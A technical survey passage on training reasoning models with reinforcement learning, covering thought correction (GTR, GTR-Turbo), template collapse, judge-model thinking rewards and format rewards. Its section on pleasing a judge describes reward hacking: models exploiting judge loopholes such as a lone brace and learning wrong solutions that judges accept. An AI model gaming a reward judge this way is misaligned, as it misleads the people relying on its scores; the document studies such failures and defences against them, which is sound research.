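$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}=-\min\big(rA,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,1-c,1+c)\,A\big),\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

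Here $r$ is the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and $c$ is how far $r$ can move from 1 before PPO, like GRPO, stops moving it further in that direction. In the GTR experiments, $c$ is 0.1.

The difficulty is in saying what the probability of an action is when the model writes a long thought $z$ first. Zhai and colleagues use a weighted sum:

$$\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;\leftarrow\;\lambda\log\pi_\theta(z\mid s)+\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s,z)$$

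The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the KL penalty strength that $\lambda$ denoted earlier. It is included because thoughts are much longer than actions. In the 24-point game, the average log-probability was −37.6 for thoughts and 0.0 for actions.

Suppose a thought has 100 tokens and an update makes each one 0.1% more likely. The whole thought becomes 10.5% more likely, which at $\lambda=1$ is enough to reach PPO's limit even if the action's own probability hasn't changed. At $\lambda=0.5$ the same change counts as 5.1%. Setting $\lambda$ close to zero causes a different problem. The thought usually names the move, so the action is practically certain once the thought is written (its log-probability is 0.0), and training the action tokens alone would leave almost nothing to adjust. In tests on the number-line game, values from 0.3 to 0.5 worked, but values of 0.7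 and above or 0.1 and below failed.

Thoughts clearly helped RL4VLM on the easier games. It averaged 45.5% over four games with thoughts and 24.3% without them. On the 24-point game, it scored only 2.3% even with thoughts.

### How GTR corrects the thoughts

GTR keeps this PPO training and adds a corrector, for which the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each turn of the card game goes as follows:

1. The agent writes a thought and an action.
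2. The corrector receives the picture, the formula so far and the thought. It identifies the cards itself, then checks whether the thought names the same cards, aims for a formula that makes 24 and picks the right next symbol. It can call a program that lists every valid formula for the cards it has identified. If it finds a mistake, it writes a corrected thought.
3. The game carries out the agent's own action, good or bad, and returns a reward.
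4. The software stores the turn for the next PPO update and adds the corrected thought to a separate collection.
5. An update lowers the sum of the PPO loss and an imitation loss on the corrected thought $\hat z$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}(s,a)-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(\hat z_t\mid s,\hat z_{<t})$$

The second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, applied only to thought tokens. PPO also trains the thoughts, although it is usually described as training the actions, because its term includes the agent's original thought with weight $\lambda$, which was 0.5 for the card game. If a bad thought happens to precede a good result, PPO reinforces that thought while the imitation loss trains the agent towards the corrected one.

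The idea of an imitation loss on thoughts comes from *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023), which trained one component to generate a thought from the task, the observations so far and the earlier thoughts, and another to choose an action given the thought. This method needs a dataset that already pairs thoughts with observations and actions, whereas GTR produces its reference thoughts during training, for whatever situations the agent encounters.

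### Why GTR keeps every correction

PPO discards its data after each round because an older version of the agent produced it. Wei and colleagues found that when they discarded the corrections too, the agent forgot earlier ones as the set it was imitating shifted. They therefore keep every correction and draw training samples from the whole collection.

This technique, Dataset Aggregation or DAgger, comes from robotics and game playing. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, designed it to address a weakness of plain imitation. A learner that copies an expert's recorded behaviour practises only in situations the expert reached. After its first mistake, it may reach an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more mistakes. If it errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's situations, it can make up to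 $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. With a 1% error rate and 20 steps, that is up to 4 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if errors did not compound.

In each round of DAgger, the learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the answers collected so far. Ross and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, at least one of the resulting policies has an error rate, in the situations it reaches itself, close to the lowest that any single policy could achieve on the pooled data. Its mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to $T$.

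Wei and colleagues cite this theorem as proof that the agent converges to the corrector's outputs, but it proves something weaker. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), which large neural networks don't have. It also measures success by agreement with the expert, here the corrector, so the corrector's mistakes count as correct answers.

### Results

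On the 24-point game, GTR did better than either of its ingredients alone, and better than its own corrector:

| Player | Success rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | −15.30 |
| Outcome reward alone (RL4VLM) | 2.5% | −12.95 |
| Imitating corrected thoughts alone | 11.0% | −2.88 |
| GPT-4o with the formula program | 13.5% | −3.59 |
| GTR | 17.5% | −2.17 |

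Imitation alone accounts for 8.5 of the 15 points gained over RL4VLM. Adding outcome reward brought the other 6.5, and the agent then outperformed the corrector. That is possible because PPO scores the agent's actual moves, regardless of the corrector's output. Checking one turn is also easier for the corrector than playing a whole game.

The second test was ALFWorld, a simulated home in which an agent finds objects, heats or cleans them and puts them away. Wei and colleagues removed the text descriptions of each scene because agents had been relying on them and neglecting the pictures. The average success rate was 0.04 with outcome reward alone and 0.17 with GTR. In this test the agent did not outperform its corrector, GPT-4o. *GTR-Turbo* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that used a different 7-billion-parameter model, reported success rates of 0.16 for GTR and 0.42 for GPT-4o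 alone.

### What the corrections contribute

A corrector's thought is plausible but may be false. GPT-4o, like the agent, can misread a card, and training with the imitation loss will then teach the agent to repeat that misreading.

Without the formula program, the corrector is too inaccurate to help. GPT-4o alone wins only 2.5% of games, and an agent trained on its corrections did not improve. The agent still read some of the cards, but its reasoning was illogical and unrelated to its moves. The follow-up paper reports that weaker correctors also helped little, with 6.5% success using a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0% using a 7-billion-parameter one, which failed to give valid guidance. GTR's success on this game therefore depends largely on a short program that computes the answers. That program could supply most of what the missing reference thoughts should contain, which is often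 not possible for harder tasks.

Results on the simpler games also suggest that GTR does more than prevent collapse. In a two-card version of the game, where collapse was not evident, GTR raised the success rate from 48.0% to 94.5%. The corrections seem to have both kept the agent's thoughts on topic and taught it how to play, so it is hard to say how much each effect contributed to the gain on the full game.

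Two further experiments changed how GTR uses the corrections. In the first, the team gradually reduced the weight on the imitation loss, hoping that the agent would learn to reason early and then explore freely. The agent performed worse than with full GTR, and its outputs suggested that collapse could return. Outcome reward alone evidently did not maintain the sound reasoning the agent had learned. The second experiment removed DAgger, which keeps every correction, and the agent improved early and then stalled.

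In the other experiment, the agent imitated the corrector's actions as well as its thoughts, and did poorly. The corrector sometimes approved responses whose thought and action did not match, and the imitation loss was strong enough to override what the agent could have learned from the game's rewards. Training actions only on reward gives the agent some protection against a bad correction, but a thought that names the next move still nearly determines the action.

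None of this shows that a corrected thought is faithful, because the corrector writes what a good player might have thought without access to whatever produced the agent's move. A judge model that only scored each thought numerically had the same limitation and helped less, raising returns somewhat but not the success rate.

### A different diagnosis

Wei and colleagues blame collapse on the lack of supervision for thoughts. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, trace a closely related failure to weak reward signals, and treat it without any corrector. In what they call template collapse, thoughts vary from sample to sample but no longer depend on the prompt. The invented hands in the 24-point game look like an example. With $X$ for the prompt and $Z$ for the thoughts, the total variety of the thoughts splits into two parts:

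$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

$H(Z\mid X)$, the entropy measured during training, is the variety among thoughts written for the same prompt. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, is how much information a thought contains about which prompt it answers. Mutual information can fall to zero while entropy stays high. To estimate it, the team computes how probable each thought would be under every prompt in a batch and checks whether the true prompt gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, thoughts unrelated to their prompts would pass 1.6% of the time. In the team's runs, this measure fell before the success rate did. A related measure, which compares a thought's probability under its own prompt with its average probability across the batch, correlated modestly with success across runs (+0.39), while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

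Their explanation starts from the fact that GRPO learns nothing from a prompt whose responses all earn the same reward. That holds for the reward term only. A KL penalty and an entropy bonus keep pushing, and when the researchers sorted prompts by how much the rewards varied, the push from these two terms was equally strong for every group. The push from the reward has an upper limit proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards:

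$$\lVert g_{\mathrm{task}}(x)\rVert\;\le\;C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)}$$

On prompts where rewards hardly vary, the other terms therefore dominate, and Wang and colleagues argue that they gradually remove the differences between prompts. This last step is the weakest, because terms that are equally strong on every prompt need not push in the same direction, and a KL penalty pulls towards an earlier model whose thoughts did depend on the prompt. A direct experiment gives better support. The researchers trained four models, each on a quarter of the prompts ranked by reward variance, and both mutual information and success fell steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest.

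The remedy is to rank prompts by reward variance at each step and train only on the top ones. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with PPO, this raised peak success from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on a slippery-ice navigation game. A vision-language model of the same size improved from 19.5% to 79.0% on a picture version of the ice game. Success did not change on a number puzzle that the PPO model already solved 97.9% of the time. With GRPO, success on the text version of the ice game fell by 3 points.

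The two diagnoses are compatible. An agent that wins 3% of its games seldom produces a group in which some attempts succeed and others fail, and GTR's training included an entropy bonus. Filtering takes much less compute than a corrector, but it can only select from the successes an agent already has, while GTR can show the agent a way to win that it has never found. The papers used different games, so their results don't show which remedy would work better on the same game.

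### Using the agent's own past as the teacher

GTR is expensive because the agent consults GPT-4o at every turn. GTR-Turbo replaces the outside corrector with an average of the agent's own earlier versions. After each update, the software saves the agent's parameters, and the teacher for round $k$ is

$$\theta_{\mathrm{teacher}}^{(k)}=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\theta^{(i)}$$

The merging method discards small parameter changes and averages only the remaining ones that agree with the majority direction, though plain averaging also gave reasonable results. In a test on saved versions from a GTR run, the merged model played better and more steadily than the latest version.

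The teacher can guide the agent in two ways. It can write its own thought for the agent to imitate. Or it can read the agent's thought and report how probable it finds each token, which is much faster. The agent's advantage then falls by the average gap between the two models' log-probabilities:

$$A'=A-\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_t\big[\log\pi_\theta(z_t)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(z_t)\big]\Big)$$

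The cut-off at zero mattered because, without it, the agent earned a bonus whenever the teacher assigned a higher probability to the agent's thought than the agent did. The gap then grew increasingly negative, and the agent moved away from the teacher it was supposed to stay close to.

Wei and colleagues tested both versions on the 24-point game for 30,000 steps, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that already won 22.0% of games. Training with outcome reward alone reduced its win rate to 3.5%. This is a clearer case of collapse than the original one because the model already had some skill to lose. GTR with GPT-4o reached 44.5%, imitation of the merged teacher 48.0%, and the probability-based version 53.5%. The probability-based version took 89 hours and about $115 in extra costs, compared with 191 hours and $308 for GTR. In ALFWorld it scored 0.15, close to GTR's 0.16.

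The game's rewards are the only outside source of truth in this process. The merged teacher is in effect a KL penalty with a moving reference. The movement matters because using the starting model as a fixed reference did not give stable improvement. For an agent that is already fairly competent, a steady reference may be enough to stop its thoughts from collapsing, even if the reference is sometimes wrong. But the reference cannot supply knowledge that none of the agent's earlier versions had. Wei and colleagues warn that the method can fail when the starting success rate is below about 5%, which would rule out the LLaVA model in the original experiment.

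### Rewarding a teacher's procedure

Imitation asks for a teacher's words. A looser constraint is to reward a model for following the same procedure. Park, Lee and Bae (2025), in *Reasoning-Aware GRPO using Process Mining*, do this with PM4GRPO, which borrows from process mining, a set of techniques for analysing records of how a process ran, such as how a company handled its orders. They treat a chain of thought as such a record. For each mathematics problem, software builds a model of the procedure in the student's thoughts and compares it with the teacher's record. Fitness measures how well the student's procedure accounts for the teacher's steps, and precision falls when it includes steps that the teacher did not take. The conformance reward combines them:

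$$R^c=\frac{2\cdot\text{fitness}\cdot\text{precision}}{\text{fitness}+\text{precision}}$$

A fitness of 0.8 and a precision of 0.6 give a score of 0.69. The total reward is this score plus the usual rewards for format and the answer.

The rewards are added, so if a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer with perfectly conforming thoughts earns as much as a right answer with thoughts that don't conform at all. A similar procedure is also weak evidence that the thoughts are true. If the record holds only the type of each step, calculations that end in 340 + 68 and 350 + 58 both count as "multiply, multiply, add." And a sound method that the teacher didn't use loses reward, as it would with any single reference thought.

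The measured gains are small. A 7-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved from 42.5% to 45.6% on the 2024 AIME problems and from 90.0% to 91.1% on MATH500, a broader set of competition problems, but fell from 49.6% to 49.3% on Minerva. Park and colleagues compare their model with its starting point and with other published models, some of which score far lower, but not with a model trained in the same way without the conformance reward. The improvement could therefore have come from the additional training on answers.

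## Scoring the thoughts with a judge model

To train a model by imitation, a teacher has to write good thoughts. A judge model only has to recognise them. It reads the thoughts $z$ and returns a score, called a thinking reward, which training usually adds to the outcome reward:

$$R(z,a)=R_{\mathrm{out}}(a)+\alpha\,R_{\mathrm{think}}(z)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the judge's score counts toward the reward. The reward now depends directly on the thoughts, so 340 + 68 can earn more than 350 + 58 although both lead to 408. A corrector would replace "17 × 20 = 350" with "17 × 20 = 340", but a judge only lowers the response's score, so the model has to come across the better version by itself.

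### From scoring steps to scoring whole thoughts

Thinking rewards grew out of step-level reward models, also known as process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) developed them for mathematics, using human labels on individual steps. These labels are expensive, and Wei and colleagues add that a fixed set cannot cover every situation an agent meets in a changing environment.

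*SophiaVL-R1* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes two more weaknesses of step-level scoring. It can hold a model to one rigid way of dividing up a problem. Single steps are also hard to judge, so a model can collect reward by repeating valid steps or adding empty ones. If the total reward is a sum over steps, writing "17 × 20 = 340" five times earns five times the reward.

Fan and colleagues therefore scored the thoughts as a whole. They used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to score about 470,000 responses between 0 and 1 for qualities such as logical soundness and lack of repetition. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter judge on 156,703 of those scores. This is much cheaper than human labelling, but the small judge also learns the large model's mistakes.

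### SAIL-RL: no credit without a right answer

Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on 70,000 problems, most of them in science and mathematics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the thoughts with three yes-or-no checks:

- **Logic:** the thoughts set the problem up properly and contain no contradictions or calculation errors.
- **Grounding:** their claims agree with the image, the question and general knowledge.
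- **Consistency:** the answer follows from the thoughts.

The thinking reward is the average of the three results. SAIL-RL multiplies it by the reward for the answer:

$$R=0.9\,R_{\mathrm{when}}\,R_{\mathrm{think}}\,R_{\mathrm{answer}}+0.1\,R_{\mathrm{format}}$$

$R_{\mathrm{when}}$ is 1 if the model chose correctly between thinking first and answering immediately. The following scores assume that it did and that the format is right. The response with 340 + 68 earns 1.0. The one with 350 + 58 earns 0.4 because it fails on logic and grounding but passes on consistency, since 408 follows from 350 + 58. A wrong answer earns 0.1 however good the thoughts are. A single failed check removes only a third of the thinking reward, so Shu and colleagues overstate the product's strictness when they compare it to a logical AND, which requires every part to be right.

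The way the scores enter the total made a large difference:

| Reward | MathVision | LogicVista |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Sum of the parts, equally weighted | 46.1% | 60.7% |
| Product, judge gives scores from 0 to 1 | 47.5% | 59.4% |
| Product, judge answers yes or no | 49.4% | 63.8% |

Only the last design clearly beat training on answers alone. When the scores for thoughts and answers were added together, a model could make up for poor thoughts with a right answer, or for a wrong answer with good thoughts. Shu and colleagues attribute the weakness of graded scores to noise, since a judge cannot reliably tell reasoning worth 0.7 from reasoning worth 0.8.

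On two more mathematics tests, the full method beat answer-only training by 3.2 and 1.6 points. Some of these gains may come from $R_{\mathrm{when}}$, which the full method also includes. Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters improved by 1.7 to 3.1 points. Replacing Gemini with an open 32-billion-parameter judge lowered scores by about one point.

The team also tracked the three checks during training. In the answer-only run, consistency fell in the later stages, meaning that answers followed less often from the thoughts before them. With the thinking reward, consistency stayed almost perfect, which is unsurprising because the model was rewarded for it. The decline in the answer-only run is more informative, because nothing in that run rewarded or penalised consistency.

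Consistency in this sense is much weaker than faithfulness. The judge is instructed to pass thoughts that conclude "1 + 1 = 3" if the answer is 3. A model that chose its answer first and then wrote thoughts to match would also pass.

### Giving the judge something to check against

A judge's task is easier when it can compare the thoughts with something. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ImpRIF*, generated instructions whose requirements a model has to work out. An instruction might, for instance, ask for half as many paragraphs as a cube has faces. Software built each instruction from a graph of reasoning steps (a cube has six faces, half of six is three), so here a reference thought does exist. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, saw the reference beside the model's thoughts and scored them for logic and correctness:

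$$R_{\mathrm{think}}=0.2\,(0.5\,s_{\mathrm{logic}}+0.5\,s_{\mathrm{correct}})$$

Code checked whether the answer met the requirements, with help from a judge in longer conversations. The task reward ran from 0 to 1, and the thinking reward could add at most 0.2 to it.

In the judge's scoring guide, "correct" is only loosely related to being right. Thoughts gain 0.2 each for containing no obvious factual errors, restating the request and checking the result, and 0.4 for detail and moderate exploration. After weighting, an obvious factual error lowers the total reward by 0.02.

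To test the judge, three annotators looked at 100 cases from training and decided whether its scores were reasonable. Agreement was 90%. This test is lenient because the annotators reviewed the judge's scores rather than producing their own.

Adding the thinking reward had little effect on the team's own test. The share of instructions followed completely went from 48.25% to 48.24% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 51.18% to 51.82% for the 8-billion-parameter model. On five outside benchmarks, most scores rose, usually by less than two points, and a few fell. Imitating the reference thoughts before reinforcement learning had a much larger effect, raising the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 19.87% to 37.21%.

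In VERITAS, the judge compares the agent's thoughts with retrieved documents. Xu, Wu and colleagues designed it for search agents (*Beyond Correctness: Rewarding Faithful Reasoning in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026). These agents alternate between thinking, querying a search engine and reading the results. Agents rewarded only for their answers often ignore what they find. One agent wrote that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, then immediately gave the correct answer, "Wilhelm Röntgen", although nothing in its thought supported it.

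The reward has three parts:

$$R=R_{\mathrm{EM}}+0.05\,R_{\mathrm{info\text{-}think}}+0.02\,R_{\mathrm{think\text{-}answer}}$$

$R_{\mathrm{EM}}$ is 1 if the answer exactly matches the stored one. For the second part, a judge model checks whether the thoughts make proper use of the retrieved text. The third part is a simple search for the answer in the last thought. Because a large judge would be too slow, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to reproduce its labels. On 100 examples one researcher labelled by hand, the small judge agreed with the human 91% of the time and Claude 85%.

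The best version used only the first two parts. Its accuracy averaged 44.7% over seven sets of questions, compared with 43.1% for an agent trained on answers alone, and its score for using evidence rose from 0.608 to 0.697. The judge that supplied the reward also gave the evidence scores, so some of that gain may reflect the judge's preferences. The score from searching for the answer in the last thought also rose, from 0.808 to 0.869, and is better evidence of improvement because it was not part of this version's reward.

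### Rewriting as a form of judgement

A model can also judge thoughts by editing them. *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-rewriting, in which the model being trained edits its own thoughts. For each problem, the model first writes four responses. If any is wrong, it writes four more and GRPO proceeds as usual. If all four are right, the model rewrites its thoughts, following an instruction to make them more organised, coherent and accurate, and then answers again from the rewritten thoughts.

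When all eight answers are right, the rewritten responses get a reward of 1 and the originals get 0, so their advantages are +1 and −1. If a rewrite leads to a wrong answer, the ordinary outcome reward applies instead. The method removes almost none of GRPO's usual training signal, because a group of right answers would otherwise have provided none.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on four tests rose from 78.2% to 78.8%, while its responses became 46% shorter. The rating of its thoughts by DeepSeek-V3, a judge not used in training, rose from 72.1 to 79.3 out of 100. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 0.4 points of accuracy, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 0.7. Rewriting a random half of all samples, whether or not the model had solved the problem, lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 77.9%.

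The gain is mainly in presentation. DeepSeek-V3 rated the thoughts for too much or too little thinking, repetition and disorder. An editor can improve all of these without finding a false step. Self-rewriting also skips the problems the model has not yet solved, where better reasoning would help most.

### Why judge scores did not win card games

Judge scores helped much less with the vision-language agent that played the 24-point game. When Wei and colleagues replaced GTR's corrector with a vision-language judge, the agent's average return rose somewhat but its success rate did not.

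An agent's return can rise even if it doesn't win more often, because cutting its illegal moves from fifteen to five adds as many points as a win. Training with a judge could teach an agent to name the right cards, which would prevent many illegal moves, without teaching it how to make 24.

The strength of the starting model probably explains much of the contrast with SAIL-RL and VERITAS. LLaVA won only 3% of its games before training, so five attempts would include a win about 14% of the time. Shu and colleagues removed problems that their starting model got wrong in all four trial attempts. Xu and colleagues introduced their judge only after the agent had trained on answers for a full pass through the data. In both cases, the judge had some good responses to choose from. Wei and colleagues likewise argue that a weak agent gets too little positive reward and stops exploring usefully.

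A model also learns less from a single number than from a corrected thought. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, while a correction specifies every token the model should have written. If the thought that wins a game has a probability of one in a thousand, a group of sixteen samples will contain it about 1.6% of the time. A judge can't reward that thought until the model samples it, but a corrector can write it immediately.

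The task may also have been too hard for the judge. Without the formula program that GTR's corrector relied on, a judge would have had trouble distinguishing a winning plan from one that was only plausible, so the comparison may partly reflect a difference in the information available to the judge and the corrector. Wei and colleagues also blame large models' ability to exploit a score.

### How a model learns to please a judge

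Every judge approves some bad responses, and training makes those responses more common because it reinforces whatever the judge approves. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) cites judges that accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct solution. Such a flaw matters only if the model produces the text that triggers it. The untrained model in that paper rarely did, as only 19 of its 174,760 responses used any of fourteen types of trick.

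Rare tricks can still spread on hard problems. Few responses to these problems are good enough to reward, so one that fools the judge may be the only one in its group with any reward. GRPO then gives it the same large advantage as it would give a single correct answer.

More often, the model learns to write wrong solutions that convince the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics with a judge model's score as the only reward. The judge was given the question and the full solution, but not the correct answer. In one problem, the model had to find how many pictures three people drew in total. It correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them to get 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters still gave the solution 0.82 out of 1.

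The table follows a model with half a billion parameters through 150 steps of training under three judges from the same family. Accuracy is on new problems, and the last column gives the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted before training and towards the end:

| Size of judge | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 45% → 99% |
| 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
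| 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |

When the true answers were used as the reward, accuracy ended at 32%, so further training alone does not explain the declines under the smaller judges. Larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers, but even the largest eventually accepted nearly half of all wrong answers.

The model moved towards the kinds of wrong answer that the unchanged judges already accepted. A judge's high agreement rate with humans, such as the 90% for ImpRIF or the 91% for VERITAS, therefore applies only to the sampled responses and can fall as the model changes. Wang's set-up is harsher than ImpRIF or VERITAS, which also reward right answers.

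### Limiting the damage from a flawed judge

The simplest protection is to keep the outcome reward dominant. In VERITAS, accuracy fell when either judge-related weight rose above 0.05. Accuracy also depended on when the evidence reward was introduced. When it applied from the first step, the agent scored 0.766 for using evidence, but its accuracy was 43.3%, barely above the 43.1% from training on answers alone. Delaying the reward lowered the evidence score to 0.697 but raised accuracy to 44.7%. Xu and colleagues think that early pressure to look faithful stopped the agent from exploring other ways to reason.

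With GRPO, a small weight protects less than it appears to. Suppose every answer in a group earns the same outcome reward and the judge's scores are $s_i$. The outcome reward drops out of the advantage, and so does the weight:

$$A_i=\frac{\alpha s_i-\alpha\,\mathrm{mean}(s)}{\alpha\,\mathrm{std}(s)}=\frac{s_i-\mathrm{mean}(s)}{\mathrm{std}(s)}$$

A weight of 0.02 then has the same effect as a weight of 2. On problems the model always gets wrong, adding a thinking reward trains it only to raise the judge's score. SAIL-RL avoids this by multiplying the rewards, so thoughts that lead to a wrong answer get no reward. Among right answers, differences in reward still depend entirely on the judge. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so a small weight would still have a small effect.

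Fan and colleagues use the outcome reward to test the judge. For each group, they compare the average thinking reward of responses with right answers, $\mu_c$, with the average for wrong ones, $\mu_w$. If the wrong answers have the better-rated thoughts, the judge's weight falls:

$$\gamma=\min\big(1,\;e^{\mu_c-\mu_w}\big),\qquad R=R_{\mathrm{out}}+\gamma\,\alpha\,e^{-\mathrm{step}/T}R_{\mathrm{think}}$$

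With averages of 0.5 for right answers and 0.8 for wrong ones, $\gamma$ is 0.74. The other exponential fades the thinking reward over the $T$ steps of training, the reverse of VERITAS's schedule. Both safeguards are mild. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so $\gamma$ never drops below 0.37, and the fade also stops at 0.37. Comparing the averages also can't catch a judge that gives a high score to 350 + 58, because that response has a right answer and so raises the average for right answers. Even so, the trained model scored 71.3% on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, compared with 69.9% for ordinary GRPO, and 48.8% on MathVerse, a similar test, compared with 45.3%.

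Judges that reason before they score may be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models severely exploited judges that scored without reasoning. Models trained with reasoning judges also scored well with a much larger judge whose scores were not used as rewards. But their scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, which could mean they had found a style that both judges score highly.

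Where an answer key exists, it is a safer check than a second judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* monitors training with an answer checker and a set of trick detectors that don't contribute to the reward, so the model gains nothing by fooling them. If the judge's scores rise while the accuracy measured by the checker stays flat, the judge is unreliable.

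## Rules on the form of the thoughts

Judge models and correctors both have to distinguish good reasoning from bad, and both make mistakes. A form constraint removes the need for that judgement. It is a rule that software can check without knowing whether the reasoning is right. A rule about tags says where the thoughts go, a rule about language says which language they use, and a rule about structure says what kinds of steps they contain and how the steps connect. (Length is also a matter of form, but it raises problems of its own.)

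Checks of this kind usually take little compute, and a model can't pass them by making a persuasive argument. However, a form rule can favour a true statement over a false one only indirectly, if at all. For example, "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 20 = 350" have the same form.

### Tags

The preprint version of DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives the reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero as a sum of two equally weighted parts:

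$$R=R_{\mathrm{acc}}+R_{\mathrm{format}}$$

The first part of the reward is for a right answer, and the second is for putting the reasoning between thinking tags. The team wanted the thoughts marked off so that people could interpret and analyse them. They put no other constraints on the reasoning because they wanted to see how it would develop by itself.

Suppose each part is worth 1 and a group contains one response of every type. GRPO then gives these advantages:

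| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, tags | 2 | +1.41 |
| Right answer, no tags | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, tags | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, no tags | 0 | −1.41 |

At first, the tags matter as much as the answer. But the model quickly learns to use them, and once every response has them, the format reward adds 1 to every score. GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the mean, so the advantages are the same as with outcome reward alone. The format reward affects training again only if the model starts dropping the tags.

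Researchers were still using tag rewards in 2026. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) adds 1.25 to the reward if the thoughts and the answer are in their tags, the thoughts are not empty and software can extract the answer. Otherwise it subtracts 1. A single word would satisfy the rule against empty thoughts. This is a practical concern because the RAGEN models kept their tags while writing less and less between them.

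### Language

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain of thought. Guo and colleagues suggest that this happened because most of the base model's training text was in those two languages. The outcome reward gave the model no reason to stop, since 408 is right whatever language the working is in. For DeepSeek-R1, the team therefore added a language-consistency reward, the share of words in the thoughts that belong to the target language:

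$$R_{\mathrm{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

To measure the effect of this reward, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency gradually got worse during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left performance on mathematics about the same and slightly lowered performance on coding. The team accepted the lower coding performance because people prefer thoughts they can read.

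They don't explain the loss, but GRPO's scaling may contribute to it. When every answer in a group is right, the scaling magnifies small differences in language scores, as it does with a judge's scores. If four right responses have language scores of 1.00, 1.00, 0.98 and 0.98, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A few foreign words then count as heavily against a response as a wrong answer, even if the response used a better method.

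The DeepSeek team also controlled the form of thoughts through their choice of training data. Partway through R1's training, they sampled new responses for fine-tuning and kept only those with right answers. They then removed responses whose thoughts mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, which left about 600,000 examples. For everyday requests, they prompted a model to write thoughts that started from what the user needed and used short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no special formatting.

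Filtering of this kind affects only the habits a model brings to the next round of reinforcement learning. In that round, the total reward still included the language reward, and the thoughts often mixed languages again, particularly when the prompts were in several languages. Clean examples alone were apparently not enough to prevent the mixing.

### How much of the gain is formatting

A rule about form can raise test scores even if it doesn't improve the reasoning. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics without answer labels. Their format reward was 1 if the response contained a box with a valid mathematical expression, and 0 otherwise, so an empty box or one containing "x +* 2" scored 0. The rule constrained only the presentation of the answer and didn't constrain the thoughts.

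For about the first 15 steps, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model trained only on format improved as fast as one trained on correct answers. About 85% of the total improvement came in this period. The format-only model barely changed from then until step 100.

The final results varied by model family. The scores below are averages over three sets of competition problems, and the last column gives the gain from format reward as a share of the gain from checking answers:

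| Starting model | Before | Format reward | Answers checked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 27.1% | 41.0% | 43.1% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72 billion | 56.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 101% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% | 59% |
| Mathstral, 7 billion | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% | 44% |

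Most of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's gain on MATH500 from format training could have come from putting answers where the checker would find them. Before training, 87.3% of its sampled responses had a valid format and 61.7% were right. If badly formatted responses never counted as right, about 71% of the well-formatted ones were right. Format training raised the share with a valid format to 96.3%. With no change in the quality of the mathematics, accuracy should have risen to about 68%, and it rose to 70.1%. Training on right answers raised accuracy to 74.0% with a slightly lower share of valid formats, about 7 points above what formatting alone would explain.

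Xin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly activates knowledge a model already has. This conclusion fits the Qwen results better than the Llama and Mathstral ones, where checking answers added much more than format reward did. It also means that a rise in accuracy early in training is weak evidence of better thoughts, because a rule that doesn't evaluate them can produce most of that rise.

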